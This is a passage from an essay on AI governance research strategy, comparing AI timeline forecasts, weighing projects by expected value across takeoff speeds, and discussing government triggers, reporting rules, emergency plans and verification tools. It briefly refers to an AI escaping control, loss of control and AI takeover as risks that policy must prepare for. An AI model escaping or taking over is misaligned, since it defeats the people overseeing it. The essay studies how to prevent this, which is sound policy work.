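Researchers can reduce this risk by describing the advantages of an AI lead together with its dangers. A briefing could say that a lead might become decisive if AI research accelerates sharply and rivals can't copy the results, but also that the leader might lose control of its system and that rivals might attack preemptively. It should also say how likely the author thinks each of these is. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observes that presenting AI as a contest between "us" and "them" wins government support while giving China a reason to race. An author who leaves out the contest may therefore get less attention from officials, at least until an accident draws attention to the other dangers.

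A forecast that names a single year is also risky, because it is easier to discredit than a range of dates with stated probabilities. Krishnan could dismiss AGI as "proven wrong" partly because others had predicted it would come very soon. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants much more work on AI safety, argues that preparation has to start with a realistic assessment of current systems.

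A private paper that advises one government how to win will look like a war plan if it leaks, whereas a public paper on preventing loss of control can be useful to every government. Chan and colleagues published theirs openly. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), a news report on the paper, summarised its third risk as weaker checks on power and did not present a decisive lead as a prize. But none of the paper's authors lists a Chinese institution, which may limit its influence in Beijing. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They also want countries to share solutions to alignment, as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing these solutions helps a rival avoid a disaster that would harm everyone, though some might also make the rival's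 AI more useful.

Researchers could test the effect of wording before relying on it. They could brief some former officials in both countries about a race between nations and others about a danger the nations share, using the same forecasts, and then ask which policies they would support.

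## Research that keeps its value across timelines and takeoff speeds

A researcher who gives officials a range of dates still has to choose a project, and one that suits the early end of the range may be useless at the late end. An emergency plan built around today's companies might be out of date by 2040, while a treaty that takes ten years to negotiate would come too late for an intelligence explosion in 2027.

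### How far apart the forecasts are

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its AI forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had sped up progress about 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

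Other forecasts are much later. Toby Ord gives his in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, about the first "general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
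|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's whole research staff | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A publicly announced system that passes cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | October 2032 |
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
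| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because their definitions differ. AI could replace AI researchers years before it replaces lawyers, and the Metaculus question also requires progress in robotics. But the AI Futures Project's second milestone is at least as demanding as the institute's, so those two groups really disagree. The panel and the Metaculus users also answered before METR's report appeared.

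In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data published by OpenAI and Google to reach the opposite conclusion. He argues that AI completes much shorter tasks in the companies' real work than the forecasts imply. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, while METR's report covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they studied.

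The forecasts also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. In November, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. A two-year research project would have to stay useful through several such revisions.

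### Choosing between two projects

Suppose project A is worth 10 if takeoff is fast and 1 otherwise, while project B is worth 4 in both cases. If p is the probability of a fast takeoff, A's expected value is 10p + (1 − p) = 1 + 9p. Someone who maximises expected value should choose A if p is above one third and B if it is below, so they only need to be confident about which side of one third p is on.

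Someone who wants an acceptable result in every scenario would choose B, because its worst result is 4 and A's is 1. They don't need to estimate p to make this choice. But B yields 6 less than A if takeoff is fast, whereas A yields only 3 less than B if it isn't, so a funder who wants to limit how much they could lose by picking the wrong project would choose A. Calling a project "robust" is therefore ambiguous unless its supporters say which kind of loss they want to limit.

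A funder could also wait for evidence. At p = 40%, A is worth 4.6 on average and B is worth 4. With a perfect warning, the funder could do A before every fast takeoff and B otherwise, for an average of 6.4. If warnings came before only half of fast takeoffs, with no false alarms, the average would still be 5.2. Waiting is better than committing to A if warnings come before more than a quarter of fast takeoffs. This assumes that A is still possible after the warning, which for most governance projects means that someone has done the slow parts beforehand.

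### Completion time and neglectedness

Now suppose A takes so long that half of fast takeoffs would happen before anyone finished it, which would make it worthless in those cases. Its average value falls to 1 + 4p. If there is also an even chance that another team would do B anyway, extra work on B is worth only 2. With p still at 40%, the ranking reverses twice:

| Assumptions | Value of A | Value of B | A is better if p is above |
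|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4.6 | 4 | 33% |
| A is too late for half of fast takeoffs | 2.6 | 4 | 75% |
| Also, another team may do B | 2.6 | 2 | 25% |

Ord applies the first adjustment to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value. The AI Futures Project's figures for 2027 alone would lower that to at most 35% to 65%. But Ord points out that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. A book three times as valuable as a quick alternative would still be slightly better if it kept only 35% of its expected value.

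Neglectedness can matter even more than completion time. *Timelines to what?* reports AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimates of how much weight each period should get in today's decisions: 15% for the years before 2029, 45% for 2029 to 2036, and 40% for later. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's work may achieve more. The essay therefore multiplies the first weight by three and divides the last by three, though it acknowledges that these numbers may be totally wrong. After rescaling, the years before 2029 count for about 44% and those after 2036 for about 13%. This adjustment could reasonably change someone's decision about whether to spend two years on a master's degree.

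In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney leans towards acting on shorter timelines, roughly the 30th percentile of a person's own distribution, partly because people who prepare for an early date can change course if it passes, whereas people who prepare for a late date can't recover the lost time if they are wrong. That reasoning works for a policy analyst, who can switch topics in a month, but not for building a research community in China, which takes many years whenever it begins.

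The choice also depends on which danger a project addresses. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) concludes that work against AI takeover probably achieves most if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away. Work on other problems, such as coups or damage to public debate, probably achieves most if full automation is more than ten years away. Such work is useful only if AI does not take over, and Forethought thinks people are more likely to prevent a takeover if they have longer to prepare. These are tentative judgements about how much work can achieve on each timeline, and a high probability of full automation in 2027 could still outweigh them.

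### Research questions in four political scenarios

A comment on Delaney's essay suggests a grid of projects and timelines to show which projects are useful in most cases. Barnett and Scher made a similar grid for MIRI's agenda, but its columns are political scenarios. They mark where each of their priority questions would help, as in this selection:

| Research question | Off Switch and Halt | US National Project | Light-Touch | Threat of Sabotage |
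|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much computing power will frontier AI need? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What should an emergency response plan contain? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How large is the US lead? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How can governments monitor known computing power? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| What is the detailed design of an Off Switch? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| How could a national project gain a decisive advantage? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
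| How can companies coordinate under light regulation? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Three other questions have marks in all four columns: how to protect algorithmic secrets, how to forecast model capabilities, and how to build a shared understanding of the risks. Most of the six questions are about measurement or preparation, as one would expect, since any government needs to know how capable AI is before it decides what to do.

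The grid is much less informative about timelines and takeoff speed, because Barnett and Scher assume in every scenario that AI will far surpass human experts and act increasingly on its own, and that alignment is hard. A question with four marks should therefore stay useful if US policy changes, but not necessarily if AI progress stalls for 15 years. Adding a fifth column for a slow takeoff and a sixth for a world where alignment proves easy would make the grid a better test. The emergency plan would probably get a mark in both, since terrorists could still misuse AI, while the Off Switch would lose some of its purpose if alignment were easy.

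### Preparing measures and deciding when to use them

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They set three priorities: seeing what happens inside AI companies, being able to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and helping society adapt to one.

For visibility, companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. The spending breakdown would help economists estimate the returns to research effort. Companies would also report incidents involving internal systems and explain how they decide to use those systems more widely. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI used for internal research or don't specify what to measure. They also suggest placing independent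 auditors inside some companies, much as American nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants.

To constrain an explosion, governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads, or require some tests to run on computers disconnected from outside networks. Chan and colleagues also recommend war games and international agreements to share information about incidents. To help society adapt, they want governments to write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control, and to fund medical defences against AI-enabled biological threats.

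METR's report shows how hard it is to choose the evidence that should activate such measures. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3-fold to threefold. If a law required action at 1.5-fold, METR's central estimate would trigger it but the low end of the range would not, so legislators would have to specify in advance which number to use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. If a company's policy leaves it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed, the dispute can use up the time the warning was meant to provide.

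Crossing a threshold also has to trigger a response. *2027*, a post on the blog therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for AI self-improvement in November. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that people outside the company were using the model by early December. The rating may have led to stricter controls inside OpenAI, but a government can't tell from the rating alone whether it did. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI has proposed a simpler measure for pacing AI, the perplexity of its base models, which is how badly they predict text. Perplexity is easier to measure than a speed-up, but it doesn't show whether people or AI made the improvement.

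A late trigger can be worse than a false alarm. If AI progress is ten times faster than normal, data take three months to reach a government, and officials need two more to act, more than four years' worth of normal progress will happen before the government responds. Governments should therefore set the first threshold low and attach cheap, reversible steps to it, such as monthly reports and more auditors. They could reserve pausing a company's research for a higher threshold, where stronger evidence would justify it.

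### Where robustness misleads

A project can look robust because it does a little good in every scenario. A general conference on AI policy is somewhat useful at any takeoff speed, while a detailed plan for shutting down an escaped AI is useless unless one escapes. If every funder demanded an acceptable result in every scenario, nobody would write the plan. Ord would apply that requirement to the field's whole portfolio, so that some people can prepare for 2027 and others for 2045. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, objects equally to plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year. Requiring a plan to avoid both problems is sensible for a government's overall strategy, but too strict for each researcher.

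Scenarios may also share an assumption that nobody has noticed. A participant in the discussion of *Which questions can't we punt* suggests that researchers who work on a question in case AI help comes too late should say so, instead of just lowering their estimate of the project's value. They would then have to ask what else is true in that case. For example, if AI is poor at strategy when the crisis comes, officials will also lack good AI advice on how to use the research.

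Other policies help in one scenario and do harm in another. Merging AI companies into one national project, for example, might be worth the concentration of power in a fast takeoff but not in a slow one. If the merger had a value of 6 in a fast takeoff and −8 in a slow one, it would make sense only if the probability of a fast takeoff were above 57%. Research on whether to merge is safer than merging, because a finding against the merger is also useful. The research still carries some risk, since a ready-made plan makes a merger easier for a government that wants one for other reasons.

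### Reporting rules, emergency plans, verification tools and space law

These four projects differ mainly in how long they take and in how much they depend on a fast takeoff:

| Project | If takeoff is fast and begins by 2028 | If AI progress is slow | Time before it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Very useful if already in force | Useful, since they would reveal the slowness | Months to a few years |
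| Emergency plans | Very useful | Useful for smaller accidents, but need updating | Weeks to months |
| Verification tools | Little use unless nearly finished | Useful if governments want an agreement | Years |
| Space law | Probably too late | Little urgency | Possibly a decade or more |

Reporting rules seem the most worthwhile of the four projects, because the data would also help people choose among the other three. In the example with A and B, a perfect warning raised the average result from 4.6 to 6.4, more than switching from B to A did. Emergency plans are nearly as good and much faster to produce. A government could write one this winter and use a war game to find out which agencies it had forgotten to include.

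Work on verification tools is less valuable if AI arrives very soon, but few companies have a reason to build them, and good ideas can take a long time to find. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord recalls how the United States and the Soviet Union proved they had destroyed nuclear-capable bombers by sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. He says people come up with such ideas only after thinking about a problem for quite a long time. An equally simple way to show that a data centre has stopped training might be worth years of work, even if there is a considerable chance it would come too late.

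The value of space law research depends on a narrower combination of events. AI must arrive late enough for diplomats to agree on rules, and robots must then expand industry fast enough for the rules to matter. Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, which makes that combination less likely. A few specialists could still draft a short agreement to postpone large claims in space, so that governments could sign it quickly if automated factories began to multiply.
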